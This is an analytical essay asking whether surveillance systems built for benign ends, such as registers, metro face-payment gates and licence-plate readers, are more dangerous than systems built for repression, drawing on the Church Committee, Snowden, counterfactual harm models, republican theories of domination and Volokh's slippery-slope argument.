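# Is surveillance built for benign ends more dangerous than surveillance built for repression?

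## The question and the two kinds of system

Surveillance infrastructure is the sensors, records, links between records, software and analysts that let someone identify people and follow what they do. Most of it exists for routine purposes. States keep registers to pay pensions, and cities put up cameras to manage traffic. Some governments also build systems specifically to find and punish opponents. One argument is that the routine systems are more dangerous, because a later or worse government that wants to persecute people would find the expensive part of the work already done. The evidence for and against this argument ranges from the population registers of the 1930s to the licence-plate readers of 2026.

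In October 2021, Moscow began letting passengers at more than 240 metro stations pay by showing their face to a camera, as Reuters reported in *Moscow says it is first to launch large-scale metro facial ID payment* (2021). Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data on residents and flag people for investigation, in a campaign aimed at Uyghurs and other Muslims. Few people would call the metro payment system the worse of the two as it stands, so the argument is about what it could become. That concern has some basis in Moscow, where a separate face-recognition system on the same metro, Sfera, has led to the arrest of activists and journalists, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow Metro biometric payment system hits 320,000 users amid surveillance fears*.

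### The parts of surveillance infrastructure

Surveillance that ends in an arrest takes several steps. Somebody has to collect data, by camera, form, card reader or wiretap, and store it. Somebody has to link the data, so that a face, a name, an address and a bank account are all tied to the same person. Somebody then has to analyze it, which today mostly means using software to search for a match or a pattern. Finally, people with the power to act on the result, usually police, have to do so.

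Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secret files of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, described most of that chain in an interview that NPR replayed in *Opinion Roundup* (2013). He said the NSA takes in everyone's communications by default, then filters, analyses and stores them, because this is the easiest way to reach the few people it wants. Storage worried him most, because it lets an official who comes to suspect someone "go back in time" and search through years in which that person had no reason to hide anything. The archive may be more useful than the sensors to anyone who takes over a system later, since a sensor such as a camera shows only the present.

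Benign-origin systems usually include collection, storage and some linkage, and often part of the analysis. With the fare gate, for example, a passenger signs up by giving the metro a photograph and linking it to a bank card. A camera at the gate then takes a new picture, and software compares the two. The operator therefore already has cameras, a file of faces, a link from each face to a bank account, and matching software that works in a crowd. It lacks a list of wanted people, alerts that direct officers to a particular station, and the officers themselves. Much of the dispute is about whether those missing pieces are really easy to add.

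The parts of a surveillance system can come from different institutions. *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) describes a woman whom police stopped in the Moscow metro after face recognition wrongly flagged her as a draftee. She said the system had used a picture that police took when they detained her at an anti-war protest. By her account, the cameras came from the metro, and the photograph and officers came from the police.

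A pension register is strong on storage and linkage but has no sensors, so it gives a person's home address but not their current location. A network of speed cameras records where a car is and when, but this reveals little about people until someone links it to the register of vehicle owners. Two systems that look harmless separately can, when linked, do the same job as a single system that looks dangerous, so linking deserves more suspicion than it tends to get.

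### Benign-origin and purpose-built repressive systems

A benign-origin system is one set up for a purpose that most of the people it covers could accept, such as welfare, transport or public health. A purpose-built repressive system is one designed from the start to find, control or punish opponents or a targeted group. Neither definition depends on the character of the government, so a dictatorship's vaccination register is benign in origin and a democracy's secret file on trade unionists is not.

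Many real systems fall between the two kinds. In colonial Kenya, from about 1920, African men had to carry the *kipande*, a document with their fingerprints and employment record. The administration treated it as labour registration, and much of its daily use was clerical, but it also let employers and police trace a man who had left a job without permission. White settlers found its purpose acceptable, but they did not have to carry it. The *kipande* does not count as benign here, because a benign system's purpose must be acceptable to most of the people it covers.

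Intelligence and counter-terrorism databases are also hard to place because they cover two populations with different interests. The NSA is the standard example. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Senate's 1975 inquiry into the intelligence agencies, pointed out in hearings printed as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) that no statute established the agency or limited its work. Only executive directives did so, and they did not define what information it could collect. Americans who had heard of the agency could accept its task of intercepting foreign communications, but nobody asked the foreigners whose messages it read. Similarly, most residents favour a terrorism watch list, while the people on it presumably oppose it.

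Officials' account of a system's purpose is weak evidence, because every government can offer a respectable one. Chinese authorities, for example, present the Xinjiang platform as a counter-terrorism tool. The system's design is better evidence, including which traits the records contain, whose behaviour triggers an alert, and who receives it. A fare gate keeps out a passenger whose card has no money on it, but it doesn't send anyone to the passenger's home. A police fingerprint database does alert officers, but about a match to a crime and, at least on paper, without regard to religion or politics. It falls somewhere between the two kinds of system, and reasonable people will disagree about where.

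### Three routes to abuse

A system with acceptable origins can come to serve abusive ends through a change of use, through inheritance or through capture.

In a change of use, the government that runs the system stays in office and uses it to watch new people. The NSA did this between 1967 and 1973. Its director, Lieutenant General Lew Allen, told the Church Committee that the agency had run a "watch list activity" at the request of other parts of government. About 1,650 Americans were on the list, among them Martin Luther King and, as declassified papers later showed, Church himself. The practice did not depend on any one decision at the top. The White House drew up and then withdrew the Huston plan for domestic spying, but the committee found that the NSA had been monitoring some citizens' overseas communications long before the plan and continued afterward.

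Inheritance means that a later government takes over the system, including its staff and passwords, by winning an election or seizing power. Capture means that an outsider gets the system or its data. An occupying army might seize the registry, an intruder might copy the database, or a foreign service might buy the contents from an insider. Snowden, who denied any wish to harm the country, told interviewers that people with comparable access could have sold secrets to Russia. He also said he had had the full rosters of everyone who worked at the NSA. Capture, like a coup, can cause harm even if the builders and every government they elect behave well.

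A system's successor is whoever controls it after its builders, whether a new government, a junta, an occupier or an intruder. When a government changes its own system's use, the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that existed when the system was built are still there and can object, as the Senate did in 1975. A government that inherits the system may have shut them down, and an occupier never answered to them. But an occupier or a thief may lack people who understand the records, whereas a government that changes its own system's use already employs them.

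### Function creep

The slow kind of change is commonly called function creep. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops reports that hundreds of publications a year were using the term, but none had examined the concept. He defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, one that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The "proper activity" is what people understand the system to be for. The change is transformative because the system becomes a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step looks like a modest extension. It is contestable because so large a change should have been debated, and nobody debated it. For Koops, calling something function creep is partly a way to demand that debate after the fact.

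The definition fits gradual drift but not sudden seizure, as when an occupier opens a population register and uses it to plan round-ups. "Repurposing" is a broader term that covers any use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one its founders intended. Several of the worst historical cases were sudden repurposing.

Arif Kornweitz makes a sharper objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed", so creep is how they normally operate. A system that controls who may enter a company's grounds can later be used to track attendance, and then to check whether workers are wearing face masks. Kornweitz thinks that treating each step as an exception gives the designers too much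 credit, because it implies that they controlled how the system was used.

The essay adds that a change in who uses a system can matter as much as a change in what it is used for. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the United States and retaliate. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, and nobody had altered the software.

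Kornweitz is right about general-purpose matching software, where uploading a new watch list is routine. The Syrian case is weaker. It documents fear but no reprisals, and someone who prefers Koops's definition could answer that a change in whom people suspect doesn't change what a system does. Kornweitz grants this about the Syrian case but considers it a fault in the definition. A larger difficulty is that repurposing can be normal while persecution stays rare, since most new uses are no more sinister than the mask check. The objection does undermine any comfort drawn from a system's original purpose. If new uses are nearly certain, the danger depends a good deal on who will choose them.

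Roadside cameras that log passing number plates are a current American case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, led an April 2026 newsletter with a story headlined "License Plate Reader Mission Creep Is Already Here".

### From Church's warning to "turnkey totalitarianism"

The worry about who will be choosing is at least fifty years old. On 17 August 1975, Church told NBC's *Meet the Press* that the United States had "the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America" (Levin Center (2021), *Frank Church and the Church Committee*). He added that if a dictator ever took charge, there would be no way to fight back, because the government could find out about any attempt to organise. In a recording from that summer, Church says there would be "no place left to hide" (Welna (2015), in *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's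 Probe*).

Church was more measured in the hearing room that October. He said the NSA's work was on the whole "properly restrained", but the watch list illustrated how the agency "could be turned inward and used against our own people". John Tower, the committee's vice chairman, thought even this went too far. He said an exhaustive investigation had established "only two major abuses in 23 years", both of them over, and that the NSA was the wrong target. In his view, it mattered more to know why officials had put names on a watch list than what the agency did once it had its orders. This is a serious reply, and people make versions of it whenever someone blames a surveillance system for what its owners did. But it works best for orders already given, which an inquiry can trace, and Church was talking about what a future president could do.

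William Binney, a mathematician who did much to automate the NSA's eavesdropping and later became a critic of it, introduced the word "turnkey" to this debate. "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state," he told Bamford (2012), in *The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center*, an article for *Wired*, holding his thumb and forefinger close together. In business, a turnkey project is finished so completely that any buyer could use it at once, while its opposite is built to one customer's order, as Popik notes in *Turnkey Tyranny*, a collection of early uses of the later phrase. The metaphor fits because a turnkey surveillance system would work for whoever came to control it.

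Binney also said, in a passage of the article that EFF (2012) highlighted, that the agency could have tapped cables at the coastal stations where they come ashore, which would have caught mostly international traffic. He said it instead chose inland switching centres, and so got most domestic traffic as well. If so, the choice of where to put the equipment determined how much a successor would inherit. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House subcommittee that the agency had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect such material inside the United States. EFF replied that its own lawsuits had produced evidence of a monitoring centre in a San Francisco telephone building.

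Snowden's version followed in June 2013. It comes from the video interview, not from *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013), the *Guardian* article that introduced Snowden to the public. In the transcript that NPR carried, Snowden argued that only policy restrains the agencies. Snowden predicted that one day "a new leader will be elected, they'll flip the switch", citing some crisis, that the public would be unable to resist, and that "it will be turn-key tyranny". Some admirers credited Snowden with coining the phrase, though Binney's version was fifteen months older. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, answered on the same programme that two presidents, a special court and committees of Congress had worked out the system and oversaw it. Both could be correct, because Woolsey was describing the checks of 2013 and Snowden was predicting a leader who would discard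 them.

By May 2026 the phrase had become a slogan. EFF's *Shut Down Turnkey Totalitarianism* (2026), an appeal for new members, credits Binney and warns that "whoever sits in power gains access to a boundless surveillance empire". The appeal was still aimed partly at the NSA. Congress was then arguing over Section 702, the law that allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications and sweeps in Americans' messages too. EFF's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026) announced that the law had lapsed that June, though the end of a legal authority does not by itself remove equipment or erase stored data.

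The appeal also groups licence-plate readers with the NSA, although the two are quite different. Church, Binney and Snowden were all talking about the NSA, a secretive agency created for interception. Plate readers are used for local policing and traffic, which are much nearer the benign end of the range. The appeal is a fund-raising text and gives no reason to treat the two alike. None of the earlier warnings included the claim that a system with decent origins is worse than one built for a secret police.

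## What "more dangerous" can mean

Calling one surveillance system more dangerous than another could mean at least four things. Severity is the harm a system does in a year when somebody uses it against people. Expected harm covers the system's whole life and allows for the chance that nobody ever abuses it. Counterfactual harm is the harm people suffer with the system minus the harm they would have suffered without it. Exposure means living under someone who could use the system against people at will, even if that person never does.

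Systems built for repression are usually more dangerous in terms of severity. They are designed to record the traits that identify the targeted group and to send alerts directly to officers who will act on them, as the Xinjiang platform does. Moscow's fare gates do neither. Repressive systems also tend to be more dangerous in terms of expected harm, because their abusers already control and use them, while a welfare register may never come under an abuser's control.

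Counterfactual harm can reverse that order. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictatorship buys a tracking system from a foreign company and does 100 units of harm a year with it for ten years, 1,000 in all. If the company had refused, a competitor would have supplied an equivalent three months later, so the company's system accounts for only 25 of those units. Suppose also that a democracy has a welfare register that would do 60 units of harm a year if an abusive government controlled it. There is a 26% chance that such a government will one day inherit the register, and that government would last ten years and could never build one itself. The register's expected counterfactual harm is 26% of 600, or 156 units. That is about six times the tracking system's 25, even though the register ranks lower on both severity and expected harm.

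The figure of 25 applies to the company's decision, because its refusal would only have caused a delay, but not to the dictatorship's. If the rulers had decided not to track anyone, no competitor would have stepped in and all 1,000 units would have disappeared, so the low counterfactual figure does not excuse the people who order the persecution.

The argument against benign-origin systems relies on the counterfactual sense, because one difference a system makes is the work it saves a successor. Someone deciding which victims to help this year should look at severity instead, and would put people in Xinjiang far ahead of people tracked by fare gates.

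### How much a ready-made system adds

The difference a system makes can be split into three factors:

Expected counterfactual harm = chance that an abuser gains control × chance that the abuser uses the system × (harm with the system − harm without it)

Security analysts divide up risk in a similar way. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, at least as a way to break it into parts. The formula here differs mainly in that it subtracts whatever the abuser would have done anyway.

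An example shows how much the subtraction matters. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of coming under an abusive government. The chance of this happening within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Suppose the government lasts ten years, uses any surveillance system it finds, and does 100 units of harm a year once it can monitor people. A unit could be any fixed amount of harm, such as one wrongful imprisonment. With a ready-made system, the government does 1,000 units of harm. Without one, it does no harm of this kind until it has built its own.

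| Time needed to build a system | Harm without the ready-made system | Harm the ready-made system adds | Expected counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 975 | 25 | 6.5 |
| Two years | 800 | 200 | 52 |
| Never able to build one | 0 | 1,000 | 260 |

A repressive government is equally likely and equally cruel in every row, but the answer varies by a factor of 40 because the time needed to build a surveillance system differs. People who disagree about systems built for benign ends may therefore agree about how likely tyranny is and how bad it would be, and differ only over how much work an existing system saves and how fast regimes have built their own.

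The three-month row may understate the danger, because opponents often have their best chance of removing a new regime in its first months. Church's warning that nobody could organise against a dictator matters most then. Suppose opponents have a one-in-ten chance of removing the government during the three months when it can't yet monitor them. The expected harm without a ready-made system then falls from 975 units to about 878, so the ready-made system now adds about 122 units, and the expected figure rises from 6.5 to 32.

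Multiplying the factors also gives the wrong answer when they are correlated. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula that US agencies used to rank terrorist targets, partly because correlations between its terms can reverse the ranking. The same can happen here. In a hypothetical case, half of all possible abusers are competent governments that would certainly use the register but could build their own in three months. The other half could never build one, and would have only a 10% chance of understanding the records they seized. On average, an abuser has a 55% chance of using the register, and the register adds about 512 units when used. Multiplying those averages gives 282 units per takeover. Calculating each group separately and then averaging gives only 62.5, because the abusers who most need the register are the least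 able to use it. The calculation therefore has to be done for each kind of successor, such as an occupier without local staff or an elected government with the whole civil service.

Another complication is that databases can substitute for each other. If a tax register and a health register would each be enough to find everyone in a targeted group, each has a counterfactual harm of zero, because deleting only one saves nobody, even though deleting both might save a thousand people. The opposite happens with records that are useful only together, such as a log of passing cars and the register of their owners. Deleting either would prevent all the harm, so each seems responsible for all of it. An official who assesses databases one at a time will underrate the tax and health registers and count the harm from the car records twice. It makes more sense to assess the whole set of records an abuser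 would inherit.

### Power that nobody has used

A system can have an expected harm close to zero and still give an official power over people. Republican political philosophers, named for the ancient Roman republic and not the American party, regard that power as a loss of freedom in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out their usual example of a slave whose master is kind and hardly ever interferes. If freedom means being left alone, this slave has plenty of it, and gains more by learning how to keep the master in a good mood. Republicans find that conclusion absurd, because the master could still whip the slave at any time.

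They call the slave's condition domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines it as being subject to another agent who can interfere in one's choices more or less at will. An employee whose boss could fire people for their political opinions, but doesn't, speaks freely only with the boss's permission, even if the employee doesn't know the boss has that power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier line of Pettit's, which says that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty. The image fits a metro whose operator can identify every passenger at the gate.

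In *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015), Andrew Roberts uses this idea to explain why a loss of privacy is bad in three situations: somebody uses what they have learned to interfere with a person; nobody interferes, but the person knows that others have the information; or nobody interferes and the person never finds out. An example of the last would be an American whose overseas messages the NSA read in 1970, and who died without hearing of it. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, it is hard to say what this person lost. On the republican account, officials had gained a power over this person, who could not control it.

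The historian Quentin Skinner took the same view of the Snowden disclosures in an interview with Richard Marshall. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, had told the House of Commons that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner answered that "the mere fact of there being surveillance takes away liberty", whatever officials promise about its use. He added that once people know about the surveillance, they may censor themselves because they can't tell what might happen to them. Self-censorship is a harm in the ordinary sense, so it counts toward expected harm even if the police never arrest anyone.

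Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have replied that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. If they are right, exposure is just expected harm again. Republican theorists answer that two people can face the same risk and still stand in different relations to power. Suppose two cities have identical cameras and the same tiny chance of misuse. In the first, the chance is tiny because the police chief is scrupulous, and in the second, because officers need a warrant and a court checks the logs. Residents of the first city depend on the chief's character and would do well to stay on good terms with the chief, which residents of the second don't need to do. That seems a real difference, though no one knows how much harm it is equivalent to.

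Exposure gives less support to fears about a later government than it might seem to. For Pettit, an agent dominates people only if it already has power over them. The possibility that some agent might acquire that power is a risk, which should worry people in proportion to how likely it is. The republican complaint is therefore against whoever controls a pension register now, while the threat from a junta that might one day seize it belongs in the expected-harm calculation.

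Pettit also holds that agents must know about their power to dominate. On this view, transport officials who don't realise that fare records could be used to trace a protester dominate nobody until one of them works it out, even though the records stay the same. This is reasonable as a claim about relations between people, but it makes exposure a poor guide to what a system could do if someone else controlled it.

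### Whether every capable state dominates its people

Any state that can collect taxes and run a police force could find and imprison almost anyone within its borders. If that ability were enough for domination, every working government would dominate its people, and it would mean little to say that a government with a large database did. Republican theorists reply that power dominates only when the people it affects do not control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it immediately and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

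Pettit thinks citizens can control a state in a comparable way. To do so, they need laws that treat like cases alike, courts independent of the government, elections, and the ability to challenge decisions in court, in the media or on the streets. By Pettit's test, this control succeeds if people who lose out from a decision have good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' ill will. For example, a driver could blame bad luck for a police stop if a camera misread the number plate and misreads everyone's plates equally often, but not if an officer had secretly added the number to a list.

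Republican theorists disagree about what kind of control over officials' power is enough. Some think it is enough that officials reliably follow rules that everyone knows. Others think the people subject to the power must have a share in directing it. The disagreement matters for surveillance because a majority can write clear rules for watching a minority. Even if officials in colonial Kenya had applied the rules of the *kipande* to the letter, the men who had to carry it would still have had no say in those rules. The first view misses what is wrong with this, so the second looks better.

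Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that popular control only moves the problem from the state to the public. Citizens can restrain a state only if together they are strong enough to resist it, and a public that strong could also overpower any individual. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave. The slave still depends on their goodwill, which Pettit has always said is not enough for freedom. Simpson concludes that nobody who lives among other people can be free in Pettit's sense, and that freedom has to depend partly on citizens' virtue.

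Pettit replies that the public is not an agent that can adopt whatever plan it likes. He compares it to a team of lifeguards, who have a drill for each kind of emergency but no general power to run the beach. A constitution gives citizens set ways to vote out a government or challenge a law, but no set way to turn on a neighbour. They might band together to do it, but that is only a possibility. Simpson could fairly answer that mobs have attacked people without a constitutional procedure for doing so. Even so, the objection doesn't make all surveillance equally dangerous. A police force with a searchable database is already organised, knows what it can do and could act immediately. Domination comes in degrees, so people are less dominated by officers who need a warrant to search the database than by officers who can search it whenever they like.

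A harder problem is that ordinary checks may not work on surveillance at all. Hoye and Monaghan argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that surveillance power has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally rely on. They propose stronger protection for privacy and a new counter-power to check surveillance. The NSA's watch list of 1967 to 1973 gives their view some support, because people had courts, newspapers and elections but could not contest a list they had never heard of. Skinner accepts that security may require some surveillance, but he says people must know in advance which activities officials monitor and why, and the agencies must answer to Parliament as well as to ministers.

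A person bringing a privacy case must usually show that someone has infringed their privacy, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret. Van der Sloot argues in *A new approach to the right to privacy* that the European Court of Human Rights has begun to apply a principle of non-domination instead.

Exposure therefore depends more on who controls a system, and under what checks, than on why somebody built it. A dictatorship's vaccination register leaves people exposed even while only nurses use it. A system built for benign ends can also be worse by this measure, because it usually covers far more people. A secret police file on 5,000 dissidents gives officers power over those 5,000, while a welfare database that any clerk can search without leaving a trace gives clerks some power over everyone in it.

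### Why the benefits stay out of the comparison

Pension registers help governments pay pensions, and speed cameras probably save lives. Anyone deciding whether to build such a system has to weigh those benefits against the danger, but the benefits do not reduce the danger, just as powering a city does not make a dam less likely to burst. If benefits counted against danger, a register useful enough to offset its risks would count as perfectly safe, and we would be comparing how much good it does with how much good a system built for repression does.

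Lawyers and engineers already keep the two questions apart. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Mass surveillance* (2024), first guarantees respect for private life, then lists the purposes for which a public authority may interfere with it, including national security, health and the country's economic well-being. A good purpose can justify an interference, but it is still an interference. In engineering, *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses consequences, vulnerability and threats first, and weighs benefits and costs in a separate final phase.

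Benefits do affect danger indirectly. People willingly sign up for a useful system and keep their details up to date, which makes the records more complete and so more harmful if abused. Governments also keep useful systems for longer. If the chance of an abusive government is 1% each year, a register has a 26% chance of falling under one within 30 years and a 45% chance within 60. The comparison of dangers should include these effects because they change how likely abuse is or how bad it would be.

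Counting benefit and harm separately also helps with the decision to build. Suppose a fare system brings 300 units of benefit over its life and has an expected counterfactual harm of 52. On these illustrative numbers, the city should build it. But if 40 of the 52 units come from keeping journey records for ten years, when the operator needs them for only three months to settle fare disputes, the city could delete the older records and lose almost none of the benefit. An official who saw only the net figure of 248 would have no reason to look for such a change.

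## The argument that existing systems make abuse cheaper

The case for deleting a metro's old journey records assumes that somebody could later do harm with them more easily than by collecting records of their own. Critics of benign-origin systems make the same assumption about registers, cameras and databases in general. Their argument has five steps:

1. Persecuting people on a large scale takes information about individuals, such as who they are and where they live.
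2. Gathering this information from nothing involves friction, which means the money, time, staff, cooperation and publicity that a surveillance system requires.
3. The builders of an existing system have already paid much of this cost. A new user therefore gets ready-made capacity, the ability to monitor people without having to build anything.
4. Control of the system passes to whoever governs next, and a new government can change the rules faster than anyone else can dismantle the system.
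5. The system's existence therefore makes abuse likelier, faster or larger.

These steps apply to a secret police archive as well as to a pension register, because a new government can inherit either. To show that the register is more dangerous, critics must also show that it would save a new government more work. That depends largely on things other than cost, such as how many people the records cover and whether they are accurate.

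### Why persecution takes information

Selective persecution requires information about individuals, but some of the bloodiest kinds of persecution do not. A government needs names and addresses when the people it wants live scattered among others, as draft evaders and members of a small church usually do. It can shell a rebellious town without knowing anyone's name, and it can frighten a whole population by arresting people more or less at random.

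A government can also find people without records. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh imagines a government that wants to confiscate guns but doesn't know who owns them. It could search every home, which would cost a great deal and anger even people who own no guns. It could rely on informers, which might be unpopular, or accept that many owners will quietly keep their weapons. If owners have already registered, the police need only search the homes of those who haven't handed their guns in.

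A government looking for members of a banned church has much the same choices. A dictatorship may spend less on informers, since frightened people denounce their neighbours, but some make false accusations out of spite. A register is most useful to a persecutor when the intended victims are hard to recognise and their neighbours won't denounce them.

### The price of following someone

For most of the twentieth century, wages did much to limit how often people were followed. GPS tracking removes that cost. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had put a GPS device on a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Five of them relied on the physical attachment of the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, relied on the length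 of the monitoring. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would once have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated costs from the pay of FBI agents and the fees that phone companies charged the police. The estimates use American prices from roughly 2009 to 2013 and are now out of date, but they show where the savings came from.

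| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, working covertly | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, working covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
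| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

A beeper shows agents roughly which way a car has gone, but two of them still have to follow it, so it saves less than two-thirds of the cost of a five-car team. With GPS, nobody has to follow the car. GPS tracking costs $240, which covers a $40 service fee and four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device, and the five-car team costs 770 times as much.

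The number of agents needed may matter more than the cost. Following one suspect around the clock with five cars, each with one agent, takes 840 agent-hours a week, or about 17 agents at the 50-hour week that Bankston and Soltani assume. A police state could probably find 1,700 agents to follow 100 opposition leaders, but it would need 168,000 to follow 10,000 ordinary members. At the cheapest carrier's price, it could get the location of all 10,000 members' phones for $300,000 without sending agents to follow them. The difficulty of physical surveillance therefore protects a movement's ordinary members much better than its leaders.

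Bankston and Soltani leave out equipment costs, so their phone figures are a fair guide to what a successor would save. Phone companies built their masts to carry calls, and a phone has to keep registering its location with the network to receive them. A police force that paid $30 to track someone for a month was using a system built for benign ends that customers had already paid for. The figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the data, so they understate the full cost of surveillance, though AI has since been making review cheaper.

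The GPS figure partly weakens the argument. A police force with no records could buy trackers and follow a few hundred cars for very little money, so inheriting a system would not save it much on that task. As surveillance gets cheaper to build, an existing system gives a successor less of a head start. The phone network remains valuable because no government could quickly get everyone to carry a tracker.

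Bankston and Soltani draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that high costs can work like an unwritten right, because police don't do what they can't afford. They suggest that courts should treat a new tracking method as a search if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the method it replaces. On this view, the law should restore some of the limits on surveillance that technology has removed.

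Making surveillance harder also hinders police work that most people want. The Nakamoto Institute's *The Case for Privacy* accepts this but argues that a government less able to harm people may be worth having even if it is also less able to protect them from criminals.

### What the builders have already paid for

A successor can save money in several ways. Volokh recommends asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a proposed policy would give the government, and what else each would make cheaper. A register provides information and a camera network provides tools. Staff who have run either for ten years have the experience to know which records are unreliable. Gun registration would also give the police legal power if guns were later banned, because an entry in the register could persuade a judge to approve a search of the owner's home.

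Volokh takes a real example, Social Security numbers, from the legal scholar Peter Swire. When the United States introduced them, people were assured that the numbers would not become national identity numbers. But numbering the population was expensive, and once the government had paid for it, using the numbers for many other purposes became tempting.

Harper, in a letter opposing a national identity card, cites the same history and then points to the Rwandan identity card, apartheid South Africa's internal passport and the Soviet *propiska*, a residence permit. Governments created the last two to control where people could live, so they show how harmful an identity system can be when it is designed for control, but they give little support to the argument about benign systems. The Social Security number shows that a welfare system can spread into other parts of life, but Harper concedes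 that recent American history doesn't suggest identity cards would be put to the worst uses. Evidence for the whole argument would have to be a system that was created for welfare and later used for the kind of control the internal passport imposed.

Companies may also build surveillance systems. Solove (2026), an American privacy scholar, argues that government surveillance and "surveillance capitalism", the collection of personal data for profit, are so closely linked that nobody can protect privacy from authoritarian government without also regulating what firms collect. The phone prices support this argument, because they show that Sprint, a private company, had location records for sale to the police.

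Most existing systems, like Moscow's fare gates, leave a persecutor some of the work to do. If a register lacks the fact a persecutor needs, such as religion, it saves only the work of finding addresses. Records are also of little use without officials who can act on them, and scholars still disagree about how much records and administration each contributed to the Holocaust. The claim that someone has already done the work is therefore much truer of some systems than of others.

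### How two votes can lead to maximum surveillance

A system can also make abuse more likely without any change of government. Volokh calls one way this happens a cost-lowering slippery slope. On any slippery slope, a decision that someone likes makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. On a cost-lowering slope, this happens because spending on the first decision covers part of the cost of the second.

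Volokh's example is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. In the moderate version, police reuse the tapes every day and have no face-recognition software, so the cameras help against street crime but are not much use for tracking the government's enemies. The maximum version adds face recognition and a permanent archive. He imagines a public in which 20% want no cameras, 20% want only the moderate version and 60% prefer the maximum. He then supposes that 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much.

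| What people want in principle | Share of the public | Willing to pay for new cameras | Unwilling to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | None | Not applicable |
| Moderate surveillance only | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Maximum surveillance | 60% | 42% | 18% |

If the government proposes maximum surveillance first, only 42% of the public vote for it, and it fails. If it first proposes the moderate version, cameras alone, the 14% who want exactly that join the 42% who would like more, and the proposal passes with 56%. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition and an archive. Because the cameras are already up, the 18% who had objected to the price now join the 42%, and maximum surveillance passes with 60%.

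The 14% who voted for cameras on the understanding that there would be no archive lose the most, because they now have the outcome they like least. The first proposal would have failed without their votes. This happened without anyone deceiving them or changing their mind about privacy. It differs from function creep as Koops defines it, since both steps are open decisions and voters can see exactly what they are choosing.

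Volokh calls the numbers "highly stylized", and the result depends on them. In a fuller version, he assumes that a proposal needs 55% to pass, to allow for a real legislature's extra hurdles. At that threshold, with his other numbers unchanged, the slide happens only if between about 8% and 31% of the people who like cameras in principle object to the cost. Maximum surveillance passes at the first attempt if fewer object, and no cameras are installed if more do.

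The slide also requires some voters to like the middle option least. The 18% would rather have no cameras than pay for them, but if the city has already bought cameras, they want full value for the money. Volokh describes another public without such voters, in which 30% want no cameras, 40% want moderate surveillance and 30% want the maximum. The moderates there can vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to block the archive, so the policy stays where they want it. He gives no survey evidence on which public is more realistic.

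Volokh's historical evidence is also thin. England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after introducing registration, and he thinks registration probably made this easier. But he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause the confiscation, and that he left out detailed case studies because such causation is so hard to establish. A fair test would also have to count the places that registered guns and never confiscated them.

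The model is most useful for explaining how an elected government comes to use its own system in new ways. In the model, the maximum version wins because 60% of voters like it in principle, so it doesn't explain how a minority could impose surveillance on everyone else. A junta needs no votes, but its budget and its number of loyal officers are limited. Cameras that are already up let it use its money and officers for arrests instead.

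### Changing the rules and dismantling the system

Volokh quotes a reply to slippery slope arguments from the philosopher van der Burg, who says that anyone who trusts the checks of a democratic society should also trust it to correct future developments. Volokh answers that different people will make the later decisions. People who want cameras without an archive can decide how to vote today, but others will decide whether to add an archive. After a coup, the people deciding might not include any of today's voters.

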